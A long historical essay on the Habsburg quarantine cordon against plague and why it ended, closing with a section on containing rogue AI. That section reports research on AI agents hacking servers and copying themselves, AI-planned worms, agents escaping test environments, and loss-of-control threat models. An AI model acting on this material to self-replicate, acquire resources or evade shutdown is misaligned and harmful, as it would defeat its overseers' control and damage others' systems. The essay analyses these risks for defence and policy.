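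The Habsburg border makes Appleby's proposal that rats became resistant to plague look even less likely. A rat population develops resistance when plague repeatedly kills the rats that lack it. Ottoman rats were probably exposed to plague far more often than Hungarian rats, so they should have become resistant first. Nothing stopped rats from crossing the border in the grain trade, either. Resistance in people is an unlikely explanation for the same reason, since hardly anyone born in Vienna after 1713 had been exposed to the disease.

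Rats may not have been very important in spreading plague anyway. Stenseth, Dean and Bramanti point out that no eyewitness in Europe described large numbers of black rats dying before or during an epidemic. This is weak evidence for the seventeenth century, when nobody suspected rats and few people would have recorded their deaths. It is stronger evidence for the years after 1900, when officials were actively looking for sick rats. If human fleas or lice spread most of the infection, resistant rats would have made little difference.

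#### Brown rats

Another theory is that the brown rat drove out the black rat, which lived closer to people. Macfarlane rejects it because brown rats did not reach England until about 1728, or most of the continent until the 1750s, long after plague had left the west. He adds that brown rats also carry plague.

For the Habsburg lands, though, the timing fits the brown rat explanation quite well. If brown rats arrived in the 1750s, they came just as the network of eighteen stations was complete, so dates alone can't separate the two explanations. A stronger objection is that the brown rat came into Europe from the east and had no reason to stop at the Sava. If it had ended plague in Hungary, it should have largely ended it in Serbia and Wallachia too. Nobody seems to have traced its spread through the Balkans closely enough to rule out a long delay there, but the delay would have had to last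 for generations.

#### Better houses and cleaner clothes

There are reasons to doubt the common eighteenth-century view that cleaner towns ended plague. Lord Kames, a Scottish judge, thought the wider streets and larger houses built after the Great Fire of 1666 had freed London from plague, and the economist Thomas Malthus wrote something similar. But the medical historian Charles Creighton noted that the fire did not burn the districts where most plague deaths had occurred. Macfarlane adds that most other European cities made few such improvements, and that many of these came after plague had gone.

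Slack accepts that people in England changed their linen more often as they grew richer, and that this probably got rid of many fleas. He thinks such changes had made serious epidemics unlikely in the more prosperous parts of Europe by the end of the eighteenth century, but that they came too late to explain the 1660s.

Historians can also read the same evidence in opposite ways. By the sixteenth century, plague in England had become mainly a disease of towns. Macfarlane considers whether better living conditions had already begun to protect the countryside. Davenport suggests that local controls on travel may have kept plague in the towns.

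In the Habsburg lands, this explanation works better for Vienna than for the border. Irig had crowded, adjoining houses in 1795, and more than half its people died, so a town on the Habsburg side could still have a terrible epidemic if plague got in. Vienna might have been less vulnerable in 1795, but no large outbreak reached it, so this can't be checked. There is also no obvious reason why Vienna would have become much safer between 1713 and 1740.

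#### Trade and climate

Changes in trade are a weak explanation for plague's disappearance. Some historians argue that northern Europeans escaped plague when they turned from the Mediterranean to the Atlantic. Thomas McKeown, a historian of medicine, thought the sea route to India was responsible because it replaced the caravans that brought infected rodents to the ports of the Levant. Macfarlane objects that both changes were too slow, and that plague disappeared just as fast from the Mediterranean parts of western Europe.

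Habsburg trade with the Ottoman Empire grew throughout the eighteenth century, which counts against this theory. More merchants and more cotton should have brought more plague if nothing had stopped it, so the growth in trade is modest evidence that the cordon worked.

BioMed Central's *A new understanding of old pandemics* describes the theory that changes in climate set off plague among rodents in Asia, and that the disease reached European ports along the trade routes about fifteen years later. Bramanti and colleagues find strong signs of this pattern in climate records, but none in records from the Alps, where a European reservoir might have been. If the climate in Asia had stopped setting off new waves of plague, Europe's epidemics could have ended without any quarantine.

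But plague kept arriving in Ottoman lands. *Plagued by a cryptic clock* contrasts continental western Europe, where plague receded after 1720 and did not return until 1899, with western Asia, where it never disappeared. Climate may explain why some decades were worse than others on both sides of the Habsburg border, but it can't explain why one side had so much more plague.

#### A weaker bacterium

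The newest explanation is that the plague bacterium became less deadly. In 2025, Ravneet Kaur Sidhu, Guillem Mas Fiol and colleagues published an experiment on *pla*, a gene that helps the bacterium reach the lymph nodes and multiply there. Plague bacteria normally have many copies of this gene, but ancient strains from about a century into each of the first two plague pandemics had fewer. The second pandemic began with the Black Death.

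The team could not infect animals with bacteria from old graves, so they used three samples collected in Vietnam in the 1990s that had lost copies of the gene in the same way. Mice infected with these samples died of bubonic plague about two days later than usual, and 85 per cent died instead of all of them. The change made no difference in mice with pneumonic plague or infection directly in the blood.

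The team's explanation is that the first waves of a pandemic killed so many rats that the survivors lived in small, scattered groups. A very deadly strain would wipe out one group and die with it. Rats infected with a weaker strain lived two days longer, so they had more time to carry it to another group.

If the weaker strain kept plague going for longer, it is an odd explanation for why plague ended. Institut Pasteur's *The plague bacillus became less virulent* (2025), the press release for the experiment, dates the loss of virulence to hundreds of years before the pandemics faded out, and its main point is that the change made them last longer. It also says the same loss of virulence probably ended the pandemics, but doesn't explain why this would have taken centuries.

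The later epidemics are a bigger problem for the idea that plague had become mild. According to Slack, plague killed 30 per cent or more of the population of towns around the Baltic, in Marseille and in Moscow in the eighteenth century, some three hundred years after the genetic change. A weaker bacterium would also have been weaker on both banks of the Sava, so it would not explain a difference between them. Hungary and Serbia could have had different strains, but if so, something was stopping the Serbian one from crossing.

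None of the rival explanations accounts well for the difference at the border, though several of the factors they cite could have helped the cordon. Cleaner clothes and fewer black rats in Vienna, for example, would have made an imported case less likely to start an epidemic.

### Testing the claim against the record

#### Before and after 1728

In the half-century before the cordon became permanent, three epidemics (1679–80, 1709–13 and 1718–19) spread widely in the Habsburg lands, or about one every sixteen years. Pešalj reports no major outbreak from 1728 until the war of 1737, and takes this as a sign that the cordon protected the monarchy well in peacetime.

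Nine years without an epidemic are not much evidence that the cordon worked. If epidemics had kept starting at random at the old rate, there would still have been about a 57 per cent chance of none in nine years. There had been a much longer gap between 1680 and 1709, when there was no permanent cordon.

The period from 1745 to 1840 is much stronger evidence of a change. At the old rate, the chance of no wide epidemic in those ninety-five years would have been about 0.3 per cent. The count before 1728 starts with an epidemic, which makes the old rate look a little too high, but leaving out the epidemic of 1679–80 raises the chance to only about 2 per cent. So something had almost certainly changed. The dates alone can't show that it was the cordon, because in the same period brown rats arrived, governments became stronger, and the Ottoman border moved much less than before.

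The comparison also depends on what the Habsburgs would have done instead of keeping a permanent cordon. In 1719 their temporary cordons had kept plague out of Austria and Bohemia, though not out of Hungary. If they had closed the border and set up inner lines every few years, they might have protected Vienna about as well. The permanent cordon probably made the most difference in Hungary, which the temporary lines had left exposed, and to trade, which those lines had interrupted.

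#### When war broke the cordon

In 1737–39 the stations and guard posts stopped functioning, and plague reached Buda. This looks like a natural experiment in which the cordon was suddenly removed. It is also strong evidence against any theory that Hungary had become unsuitable for plague by then.

But besides removing the guards, the war moved soldiers and refugees across the country and probably left many of them hungry and crowded. War could spread plague even in places that had never had such a cordon. Davenport, for example, blames the Great Northern War for the extensive outbreaks around the Baltic between 1708 and 1712. So some of the 1738–39 epidemic would have happened even if the stations had stayed open.

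Hungary seems to have escaped the plague in Serbia during the Habsburgs' next war with the Ottomans, in 1788–91. The cordon may have held better this time, or the armies may have had less contact with infected places. It is hard to tell which with only two wars to compare.

#### Weak guards and shorter quarantine

If the guards mattered, plague should have got in most often where they were weakest. Transylvania relied on badly trained peasants until the 1760s and had an outbreak in 1755–56. After border soldiers took over, it had one more with a firm date, in 1770–71. Two outbreaks are too few to show a pattern, even though their timing seems to fit. If they had fallen at random in the hundred years after 1753, there would have been a 24 per cent chance of at least one in the first thirteen years.

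Comparing Transylvania with the western frontier doesn't help much either. Srem and the Croatian and Slavonian border had well-organised guards throughout, but also two dated outbreaks. Transylvania faced Wallachia and Moldavia, where plague was slightly more common than in Serbia and Bosnia, and in 1770 there was a war nearby. Its mountains were also harder to watch than a river.

The reform of 1785 is a better test because it ended quarantine in healthy times for most travellers, along the whole land border at once. If that quarantine had regularly been keeping infections out, outbreaks should have become more common after the reform.

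Outbreaks did not become more frequent after the reform. Two can be firmly dated to the thirty-two years before it, and two to the sixty-eight years after it. Another, in East Galicia at an unknown date before 1801, might belong to either period. These numbers are small, the danger may have fallen for other reasons, and the reform may have let in the infection that reached Srem in 1795. Still, there is no sign in the record that the extra weeks of quarantine in healthy years did much good. If the cordon worked, it was probably mainly because of the guards, the treatment of goods and the stricter rules that applied once there was news of plague.

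#### Neighbours

Venice, Poland and Russia had no permanent land cordon against the Ottoman Empire, and all had serious outbreaks in the second half of the eighteenth century. Pešalj argues that they were less exposed to plague than the Habsburgs. The sea separated Dalmatia from the rest of Venice's territory, and thinly populated steppe lay between the Ottomans and the centres of Poland and Russia, while Hungary directly adjoined Austria and Bohemia. So the monarchy had the most dangerous border but, after the 1740s, a better record against plague than Russia at least.

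This is fairly good evidence for the cordon, but the neighbours differed from the Habsburg lands in other ways. Russian troops brought plague home from a war in Moldavia that the Habsburgs stayed out of. Dalmatia was a narrow strip next to Bosnia, so all of it was close to the danger, whereas most of the Habsburg lands were far away. Lika or Slavonia would be a fairer comparison for Dalmatia, but both are small areas with few outbreaks to count.

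Historians also have no example of a European state that left plague unchecked. Slack (2021), in *Perceptions of plague in eighteenth-century Europe*, finds that governments unanimously insisted on strict quarantine, even though physicians were more divided than ever about whether plague was contagious. Some thought compulsory quarantine was cruel and made things worse. Historians can compare a permanent cordon with temporary ones, but the only large example of doing without quarantine is the Ottoman Empire itself before 1838.

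#### Both sides of the same river

The best evidence that the cordon mattered is the difference in plague years between the Habsburg and Ottoman sides. Bronza lists 41 plague years in the century for Serbia, Bosnia and Herzegovina. If they were spread evenly, about 19 fell between 1753 and 1799. Dated outbreaks on the Habsburg side covered six years in the same period.

By this count, plague was about three times as common on the Ottoman side. The real difference was probably larger, because the six plague years on the Habsburg side come from the whole border, while the nineteen on the Ottoman side come from only part of it. Each Habsburg outbreak also stayed within one or two provinces. But the counts use different standards. The Ottoman figure may include years when somebody mistook another fever for plague, or when only a few villages had cases. Habsburg outbreaks that small may be missing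 from the record.

People on both banks of the Sava had relatives across the river, and in many places they probably lived in similar houses. Climate, rats and the bacterium can't have differed much between the banks, but the health controls did. Comparing the two banks is therefore more convincing than comparing Belgrade with Vienna.

However, the two sides of the border differed in more than quarantine. People could travel to Serbia from Istanbul or Thessaloniki, within the same empire, without being held anywhere, so plague could reach it repeatedly from the south. The disease had to travel further to reach Hungary, and even without guards it would sometimes have died out before getting there. Habsburg officials could also close off a street or a town, as they did in Vukovar in 1795. The contrast therefore reflects the combined effect of the cordon, the local controls behind it and the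 greater distance from the main centres of plague.

Good local control alone might have been enough. When plague came back to Europe by ship after 1899, the authorities usually stopped it near the port, and Stenseth, Dean and Bramanti count only 457 recorded deaths up to 1950. In Glasgow in 1900, officials traced and isolated contacts, cleaned houses and prevented large gatherings at wakes. The outbreak ended after thirty-five cases, and a later reconstruction of who had infected whom supports the view that reducing contact with the sick worked. But Glasgow's doctors had modern bacteriology and a good hospital system, while the district surgeon in Irig had mistaken plague for putrid fever. A country that depended on surgeons like him had more reason to stop plague at the border.

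#### What a proper study would need

No one seems to have measured the cordon's effect statistically. The simple calculations above show that luck is unlikely to explain ninety-five years without a wide epidemic, but they can't separate the effects of the guards, the stations, the local authorities and everything else that changed.

Davenport's work on smallpox in England suggests what such a study might look like. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, smallpox caused about 8 per cent of deaths in northern rural parishes but only 4 per cent in southern ones. In the north, 90 to 95 per cent of the victims were children under ten, which means almost everyone caught the disease early. In the south, at least a fifth of the victims were adults, and in some places all of them were, so many people had grown up without being exposed to it. Statistical tests did not support other explanations,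 such as differences in record-keeping or settlement. Davenport concludes that southern communities had kept smallpox away by closing fairs and markets and isolating the sick, and that these measures also protected neighbouring parishes that did neither.

A historian of the cordon would need similar burial records from villages on both banks of the Sava over many decades, along with the number of guards and amount of traffic on each stretch. Collecting the Habsburg half of this evidence looks possible, since Maksić has already used Vukovar's registers to correct the official death toll for 1795. Good Ottoman records would be harder to find, and without them nobody can tell how much of the difference between the two banks predated the guards.

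## Why was the cordon given up?

Around 1840 plague stopped on the Ottoman side of the Sava too, so the two banks no longer differed. It was gone from the Balkans by 1840, from Syria by 1842, from Anatolia by 1843 and from Egypt by 1844. It lingered in remote districts far from Zemun. The Habsburg government kept its border stations for at least another ten years. By the time it gave them up, many physicians and merchants had turned against quarantine, largely because of a different disease.

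### Did Ottoman quarantine end the plague?

The Ottomans had long used quarantine in emergencies. *Ottoman and Egyptian Quarantines and European Debates on Plague in the 1830s–1840s* (Hamed Troyansky, 2021) reports that people who reached Istanbul from infected regions in the seventeenth century had to wait seven days, and that temporary cordons sometimes separated healthy provinces from sick ones. The first permanent quarantine complex opened in Istanbul in 1831, during a cholera epidemic. In 1838 the government created a Supreme Council of Health, which ran fifty-nine stations, sixteen of them inland. Egypt, whose governor Mehmet Ali had made himself almost independent, started earlier and had a large station at Alexandria by 1833. Both governments also had a commercial motive, because European ports would not accept their ships on equal terms without recognised health papers.

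The best argument that quarantine ended the plague is the timing. Sandison, a British consul, wrote in 1842 that he could not remember plague ever declining so much throughout Turkish territory. He dated the decline from the opening of the quarantines, although he thought they were badly run. An anonymous British review of Grohmann's *Plague-Contagion in Egypt, and Its Source* (1845) quotes him, along with Francesco Grassi, the Italian physician who led Egypt's quarantine board. Grassi counted ten arrivals of plague at the port of Alexandria between 1831 and 1837. He said the station contained eight of them, and the other two got into Egypt because officials had not applied the same rules.

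Grassi also described an epidemic at Alexandria in 1834. A naval squadron of 16,000 people stayed isolated and healthy, while ships in the same position that had contact with the shore lost many people. Grassi was defending his own institution, but the comparison is a good one because the crews differed mainly in their contact with the town. It shows that isolation could protect people during an epidemic, though not that it could rid a whole country of plague.

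Daniel Panzac's work on Ottoman plague is often cited in favour of quarantine, but he was unsure about quarantine's role. Panzac (1987), in *La peste dans l'Empire ottoman (1700-1850)*, found such quick results puzzling. He thought the plague's retreat had begun in 1824, before the Turkish stations existed, and that they only hastened it. He had found good signs of temporary reservoirs in Albania, Wallachia and Moldavia, Istanbul, Anatolia and Egypt, and suggested that some of these had died out naturally. He thought the cause was probably the spread among wild rodents of pseudotuberculosis, a related infection that makes them immune to plague.

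This would explain how plague could vanish from places that quarantine could not reach. But a starting date of 1824 fits poorly with the severe epidemics of 1828–29 and 1835–38. The immunising disease would also have had to reach rodents from Albania to the Nile within a couple of decades. Panzac offers the explanation only as a possibility.

Quarantine alone does not easily explain why plague disappeared from Egypt. The country had a modern quarantine station five years before the Ottoman council existed, yet plague killed some 75,000 people in Cairo in the mid-1830s, and Egypt was the last of the four regions to be free of it. Control of the disease inside the country changed in the 1840s. Sir William Pym, a British quarantine official who visited in 1844 and 1845, found physicians stationed in every district of Lower Egypt with orders to separate the sick at once and isolate their families.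 An anonymous British review of the *Rapport à l'Académie Royale de Médecine sur la Peste et les Quarantaines* (1847) prints his account.

Quarantine probably caused much of plague's decline, but not all of it. Even badly run stations could have helped where ships and caravans kept bringing the disease back. Where plague persisted in wild rodents, some natural change is a more likely explanation.

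### A new line further out

In June 1828 a Russian army at war with the Ottomans entered Wallachia and Moldavia, the principalities across the Carpathians from Transylvania. Plague spread with the war. The official toll in the two principalities was 26,302 civilians and 9,557 Russian soldiers, according to Securing Europe's *Security in times of plague and cholera*. The peace treaty of 1829 let both principalities set up their own cordons and quarantines.

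The result was a quarantine line along the lower Danube, hundreds of kilometres in front of the Habsburg one. Trausan Matu and Buda (2025) list eleven stations in Wallachia and one in Moldavia, at Galați. A Russian general oversaw them until the Russian governor replaced him with another trusted general, Nicolae Mavros. Russia wanted the principalities as an outpost for its own defences, but Transylvania benefited too.

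Serbia did something similar after it gained autonomy in 1830. Habsburg border restrictions kept hurting Serbian traders, and *Preventive Measures Against the Spread of the Plague* gives this as one reason Serbia's ruler, Prince Miloš Obrenović, opened quarantine stations and brought in doctors. The delays at Zemun had given Serbia a reason to stop plague before it reached the Habsburg border.

By the 1840s, a merchant travelling from Istanbul through Serbia passed through a Serbian quarantine before reaching the Habsburg bank. The Serbian line did not cover Bosnia, which stayed under direct Ottoman rule and faced most of the Croatian and Slavonian border. There the Habsburgs still depended on their own guards and whatever protection the Ottoman stations gave.

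### Cholera in 1831

Cholera reached Europe from India at the end of the 1820s, and the Habsburg government prepared for it as if it were plague. In 1830 the government printed the Austrian health authorities' *Instruction für die Sanitäts-Behörden*, which told officials and quarantine staff how to keep the disease from crossing the Russian border, and Emperor Francis I put a military cordon there.

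Keber (2022), in *Carniola's Defense Mechanism for Protection against the First Cholera Epidemic in Europe*, reports that the cordon seemed to work for a while, but in the spring of 1831 cholera broke out behind it, in eastern Galicia. Two more cordons, on the rivers San and Vistula, failed to keep it there. Others were meant to protect parts of Hungary, but in June the disease appeared at Tisza-Ujlak, on the upper Tisza. Men rafting salt downriver spread it, and it had reached the Danube by mid-July.

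The government now tried to save the Austrian provinces by cutting them off from Hungary, as it had in 1712. On 10 July, Lower Austria's notice *Die Aufstellung eines Militär-Cordons an der Gränze von Ungarn* announced a military cordon on the Hungarian border. Further south, in Carniola, now part of Slovenia, officials had 516 men to watch the hills and forests between the Sava and Rijeka. Only half could be on duty at a time, and the view was growing that even regular troops could not have controlled the whole line. The officials also had two weeks to build quarantine stations. A master carpenter found thirty men within a day, but half refused the work.

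Hungary recorded 435,330 cholera cases in 1831–32, and about 188,000 people died, at least forty times as many as the plague killed in Srem in 1795–96. The cordons also helped to cause riots. In Pest, students who wanted to go home marched on the closed bridge to Buda on 17 July. The authorities let them across, but the crowd that had joined them smashed windows and pulled down the quarantine building, and soldiers killed seven people. About 45,000 people joined a peasant uprising elsewhere in Hungary.

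The emperor gave up on the cholera cordons within months. Quarantine fell from twenty days to ten on 26 September and to five on 10 October, and he abolished the cordons on 14 October. He wrote to one of his ministers that the measures had done more harm than the disease. He said the soldiers on the cordons had caught cholera more often than other people and spread it, fear of infection had kept patients from getting help, and thousands had lost their income.

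#### Why the plague methods failed

People catch cholera from food or water contaminated with the bacterium *Vibrio cholerae*. The incubation period runs from less than a day to five days (Visser 2011, *Urban Developments in the Time of Cholera*), so twenty days of quarantine was more than long enough, and the cordon's trouble with cholera had another cause.

Most people who catch cholera have mild symptoms or none, but they still shed the bacteria for several days. A surgeon who inspected travellers from a distance had little chance of spotting such mild or symptomless cases, whereas people with plague soon became obviously ill.

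Cholera was much harder to contain because it spread through water. Plague usually moved from one household to another with people, fleas and baggage, which gave someone like Gellei in Vukovar a chance to act before it spread further. A contaminated river or well could infect a whole district at once, a danger the station staff had never had to consider. At Pančevo, travellers and townspeople shared river water, which mattered little with plague but would have been very dangerous with cholera. Airing wool did not help against cholera, nor did driving cattle neck-deep through water at the Carniolan crossings.

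Cholera reached Hungary in 1831 chiefly from Galicia, where the government had improvised its defences in a few months, though it also came through the Danubian principalities. The main failure was therefore in Galicia, not on the permanent cordon along the Ottoman border. Some places behind temporary lines escaped. Austria-Forum's *Cholera* credits a cordon with sparing Tyrol, and Carniola had no epidemic until 1836. But Carniola's cordon was lifted in September 1831, so luck or geography must explain most of the five years it went without an epidemic.

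People wrongly took this as evidence that quarantine failed against plague. According to the University of Graz's account of the border, people abruptly lost trust in quarantines and cordons in 1831. Weigl writes in *Die Choleraepidemien in den österreichischen Alpenländern im 19. Jahrhundert* that the cordon and its early warnings had kept plague out of the core of the monarchy but were useless against cholera. The government began to spend money on drinking water and sewers instead, though too little. When cholera approached again in 1848, Hungary's new government promised not to use measures that would only cause panic and hold up transport.

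### The campaign against quarantine

Merchants had complained about quarantine for a century, but steamships made the delay look much worse. Around 1840 the fastest ship from Istanbul reached Marseille in fourteen days, so forty days of quarantine made the journey nearly four times as long. Austrian Lloyd, the monarchy's largest shipping company, ran lines between Istanbul and Alexandria and lobbied Vienna for shorter terms. Britain had won better access to the Ottoman market by a treaty of 1838 and did not want its merchants to lose that benefit to quarantine delays.

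Governments' views on quarantine depended largely on their trade and their distance from the Ottoman ports. Britain, Austria and the Netherlands wanted shorter quarantines. Spain, Sardinia and Greece, with long memories of plague arriving by sea, wanted to keep the existing ones. So did Russia, which had less trade to lose and was much closer. A fast ship from Istanbul could reach Odessa in only thirty hours. A passenger infected in Istanbul would normally fall ill before reaching Marseille, but he could land in Odessa still feeling well. The Habsburg land border was more like Odessa, since crossing the Sava from Bosnia took a few minutes by boat. The case for relaxing quarantine was therefore stronger at Trieste than on the Sava.

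#### Physicians who denied contagion

Some physicians went further and denied that plague passed from person to person. They blamed bad air, swamps and filthy housing, and wanted governments to clean up towns instead of holding up ships. The best known was Antoine Clot, known as Clot Bey, a Frenchman who ran Egypt's military medical service. He inoculated himself three times with the blood of a plague patient and stayed well. His commission also made four condemned criminals sleep in victims' beds and inoculated them with blood or pus. Two developed symptoms and one died, which did not support his view. Another Frenchman, Arsène-François Bulard, lay in plague patients' unchanged beds in Istanbul to show that it was safe. He later changed his mind and quarrelled with Clot.

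These men were partly right, since bubonic plague usually spreads through fleas rather than touch. But a volunteer whose bed happened to contain no infected fleas could stay healthy and draw the wrong conclusion about quarantine.

In 1846 a committee of the French Academy of Medicine concluded that the foul surroundings of plague patients, rather than the patients themselves, infected others. An 1847 review objected that the committee had overlooked the plagues of Malta in 1813 and Corfu in 1816, which were recent, well described and hard to blame on local conditions. The Academy also judged quarantine ineffective against cholera, as did Britain's Royal College of Physicians in 1848.

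#### What the defenders replied

Grassi thought governments could abolish quarantine and pull down the stations once they had ended plague in the East, and he wanted European rulers to help wipe it out there, by force if persuasion failed. He warned that if governments relaxed the precautions before then, plague would soon be back in Europe.

Russia sent two medical expeditions to the Middle East in the 1840s, partly to answer the French. Artemii Rafalovich, a physician from Odessa who led the second, collected cases in which plague seemed to travel with people. In one, Christian pilgrims in quarantine at Jaffa hid the body of a newborn who had died of the disease. After their release they stayed at a monastery with no history of plague, where it broke out among them and killed some of the clergy. Rafalovich also opened a two-month-old grave in Izmir to test the theory that graveyards gave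 off plague vapours. The body was badly decomposed but had no smell, which he took as proof that the graves gave off no such vapour. This was poor evidence about plague. His observation that plague had disappeared from Istanbul while the cemeteries remained was better evidence against the theory.

Defenders of quarantine mostly accepted that it was too long. Rafalovich put the incubation period at eight to ten days. J. F. R. Grohmann, a physician who wrote to persuade the Austrian government, supported quarantine in general but seems to have thought the limit was five days, and the 1847 reviewer thought it was ten. Joseph II had already adopted ten days for travellers in suspicious times in 1785. So apart from those who denied contagion entirely, the two sides were arguing about a week or two of quarantine and about whether to trust health certificates from Alexandria.

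### Taking it apart

The government relaxed quarantine at its ports first. Between 1841 and 1843 Austria began to recognise clean health papers from the eastern Mediterranean. It cut the quarantine for ships carrying them to sixteen days from Egypt, fourteen from Syria and eleven from Anatolia. In 1844 it shortened the terms again for all vessels from the Middle East, with or without clean papers. The 1847 reviewer called quarantine at Trieste merely nominal and noted that this was drawing ships away from Marseille and the Italian ports. He thought this was why Prince Metternich, the Austrian chancellor, kept putting off a congress to agree on a uniform quarantine period. France and Britain followed in 1847 by abolishing quarantine for ships that arrived from the Levant with clean papers.

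Quarantine on the lower Danube had become a political dispute. Foreign merchants believed that Russia was using it to hold back grain exports from Wallachia and Moldavia, which competed with Russian grain. Patrick O'Brien, a British agent who passed through in 1853, described the quarantine as several days of polite imprisonment during which the police could ask about his political opinions. Delegates from twelve states spent six months in Paris in 1851–52 trying to agree on common rules, but achieved little in practice.

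After Russia lost the Crimean War, the Treaty of Paris of 1856 opened the Danube. The University of Graz account says the treaty freed the river from permanent quarantines, while Securing Europe says it reformed them and put them under international control. Either way, the treaty applied only to traffic on the Danube, and Vienna could still decide whether to keep or close the stations in the Carpathian passes and on the Una.

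The guards went separately, as the Military Border came to an end:

| Date | What changed | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1841–44 | Shorter quarantine for ships | Adriatic ports |
| 1851 | End of the Military Border in Transylvania | Carpathians |
| 1856 | End of permanent quarantine for river traffic | Danube |
| 1850s | End of regular health checks on travellers | Land border |
| 1871 | The emperor starts to break up the rest of the Military Border | Croatia, Slavonia and the Banat |
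| 1881 | Croatia absorbs the last districts | Croatia and Slavonia |

This explains why historians give different end dates. Pešalj writes about controls on travellers, so he dates the system from the 1720s to the 1850s. The 1871 in the title of Rothenberg's article most likely refers to the army's withdrawal from the border. Border soldiers still had to watch for smugglers and bandits after the quarantine ended, so their duties may have changed little. The 1850s are the better end date for the Habsburgs' defence against plague.

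### Was it safe to stop?

On local evidence alone, the cordon was not kept much longer than it was needed. The two long lulls in plague in the eighteenth century had each lasted about fifteen years, so a decade without cases in the Balkans was weak evidence that the disease had gone. If the last Balkan cases came around 1840, an official who looked only at Serbia and Bosnia could not have told the end of plague from another lull until about 1855, which is roughly when the checks stopped.

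News from further away was more convincing evidence that the plague had ended. Panzac found no reports of plague anywhere in the Levant after 1844, whereas Istanbul had been free of it in only thirty-six years of the eighteenth century. If each year had been independent, the chance of twelve plague-free years in a row in Istanbul would have been 0.36^12, or about one in 200,000. The true chance was higher because plague-free years tended to cluster, but by 1856 it was hard to believe that the plague had only paused.

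Nothing suggests that officials in Vienna reasoned this way, but they did have much better information than their predecessors. Austria had a delegate on the health boards in both Istanbul and Alexandria, and Ottoman and Egyptian rules required a European-trained physician at every station. In 1849 the Austrian government also sent a medical team to study epidemics in Egypt. Because the government could expect its own delegates to report an outbreak, it had less need to detain every traveller as a precaution.

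The reports could still be wrong, since the people who wrote them often had an interest in keeping trade open. But on the land border, at least, events followed roughly the order Grassi had asked for. Plague disappeared first, and the Habsburgs stopped quarantining travellers afterwards. They had begun to do so earlier at the ports, in 1841, while Egypt still had plague, and no epidemic followed.

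Customs revenue and the army's cheap supply of soldiers probably helped keep the land cordon going in its last years, mostly at the expense of border families.

The Habsburg monarchy still had some form of cordon to its south after giving up its own. Christian Promitzer, in a chapter of *Trennen, Verbinden, Überschreiten* (Fata 2024), writes of "sanitary buffer zones" on the monarchy's southern border up to 1912. After the Treaty of Berlin in 1878, the new Balkan states quickly set up their own cordons against what was left of the Ottoman Empire, and their governments, rather than Vienna, had to provide the guards.

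## What does the cordon show about containing rogue AI that cannot be eliminated?

The Habsburgs could stop quarantining travellers because plague eventually disappeared from the Ottoman side. Some AI researchers worry about a rogue AI population that might never disappear. An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that can carry out long tasks on a computer. A rogue population would consist of agents that run outside anyone's control and keep themselves going by copying themselves or acquiring computing resources. If nobody could wipe out such a population, everyone would have to keep it out of their own systems for years while still using the internet for ordinary business.

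The cordon is a weak precedent for containing rogue AI that cannot be eliminated, because most of the conditions that helped the cordon work are missing or only partly present for AI. Some of its methods still apply.

### Who has described this, and how likely is it?

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, set out a "rogue replication" threat model in 2024. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) credits METR with defining agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate kind of threat.

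Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, starts from the 2026 International AI Safety Report's broad definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Where control can still be regained, governments would first contain the AI by cutting off the data centres, networks or power it needs, and then eliminate it. They would lift the restrictions only after that, because otherwise the danger would start again. If elimination kept failing, they would be left with permanent containment.

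A rogue AI that cannot be eliminated is a real possibility. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, studied three ways to fight a rogue AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity: nuclear explosions in space that would damage electronics on the ground, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI tools that would hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computers. None looked reliable. Even a successful attack on the internet's routing system would "contain, but not eradicate" the AI. Vermeer did not study local measures such as dividing networks into separate segments, which are the closest equivalent to a cordon.

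Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the International AI Safety Report found that some consider loss of control implausible while others take it seriously. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls the risk increasingly plausible. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) also quotes a sceptic, the computing professor Vishal Misra. He thinks the agents in recent incidents did what their training had taught them and that the security around them was extremely lax.

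METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation communicated and coordinated an attack on another company. That is still some way from a self-sustaining population. Sourbut (2026) writes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents have already broken into other people's systems and out of their own test environments, but that full escape remains hypothetical.

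### How well can AI copy itself?

Air and colleagues told AI agents to break into a server and set up a working copy of an AI model there. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81 per cent of the attempts it did not refuse, up from 6 per cent for a model released nine months earlier. It could not access its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so it installed a different model. Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller model that anyone can download, copied itself in 33 per cent of attempts. In one demonstration it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in two hours and forty-one minutes, without human help after the first instruction.

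The targets were easy because each had a single, simple flaw and none of the defences a company would normally have, and the researchers told the agents where to find them. Copies also needed machines with powerful graphics processors, the chips that run AI models. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding such machines that are both reachable and badly protected. But newer models have come out since, so the success rates may be out of date.

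*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which ran longer and used more varied machines. The researchers built a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to another, and had an AI model plan its attacks. They planted common weaknesses in an isolated network of thirty-three machines and released the worm there fifteen times. After a week, it had spread to about twenty machines on average. It ran its model on the graphics processors of machines it had infected and used the less powerful machines as footholds.

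An AI that can copy itself may not try to. Air and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, although the models' measured ability rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. But *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested twenty-one agents in realistic work settings without directly telling them to replicate, and found that the risk of replication was widespread but highly dependent on context. A person could also release a self-copying agent on purpose.

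### Quarantine as a model for AI

*Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) notes that researchers have long given malicious software a reproduction number, as they do for epidemics. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) extends the comparison with disease to AI agents' working sessions. In its model, a session can go rogue by itself or after receiving a harmful message from another session, and it can infect others until it recovers or somebody isolates it. The rates of contact and recovery still need measuring. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes a "swarm quarantine" that would freeze suspect agents and let the rest keep working.

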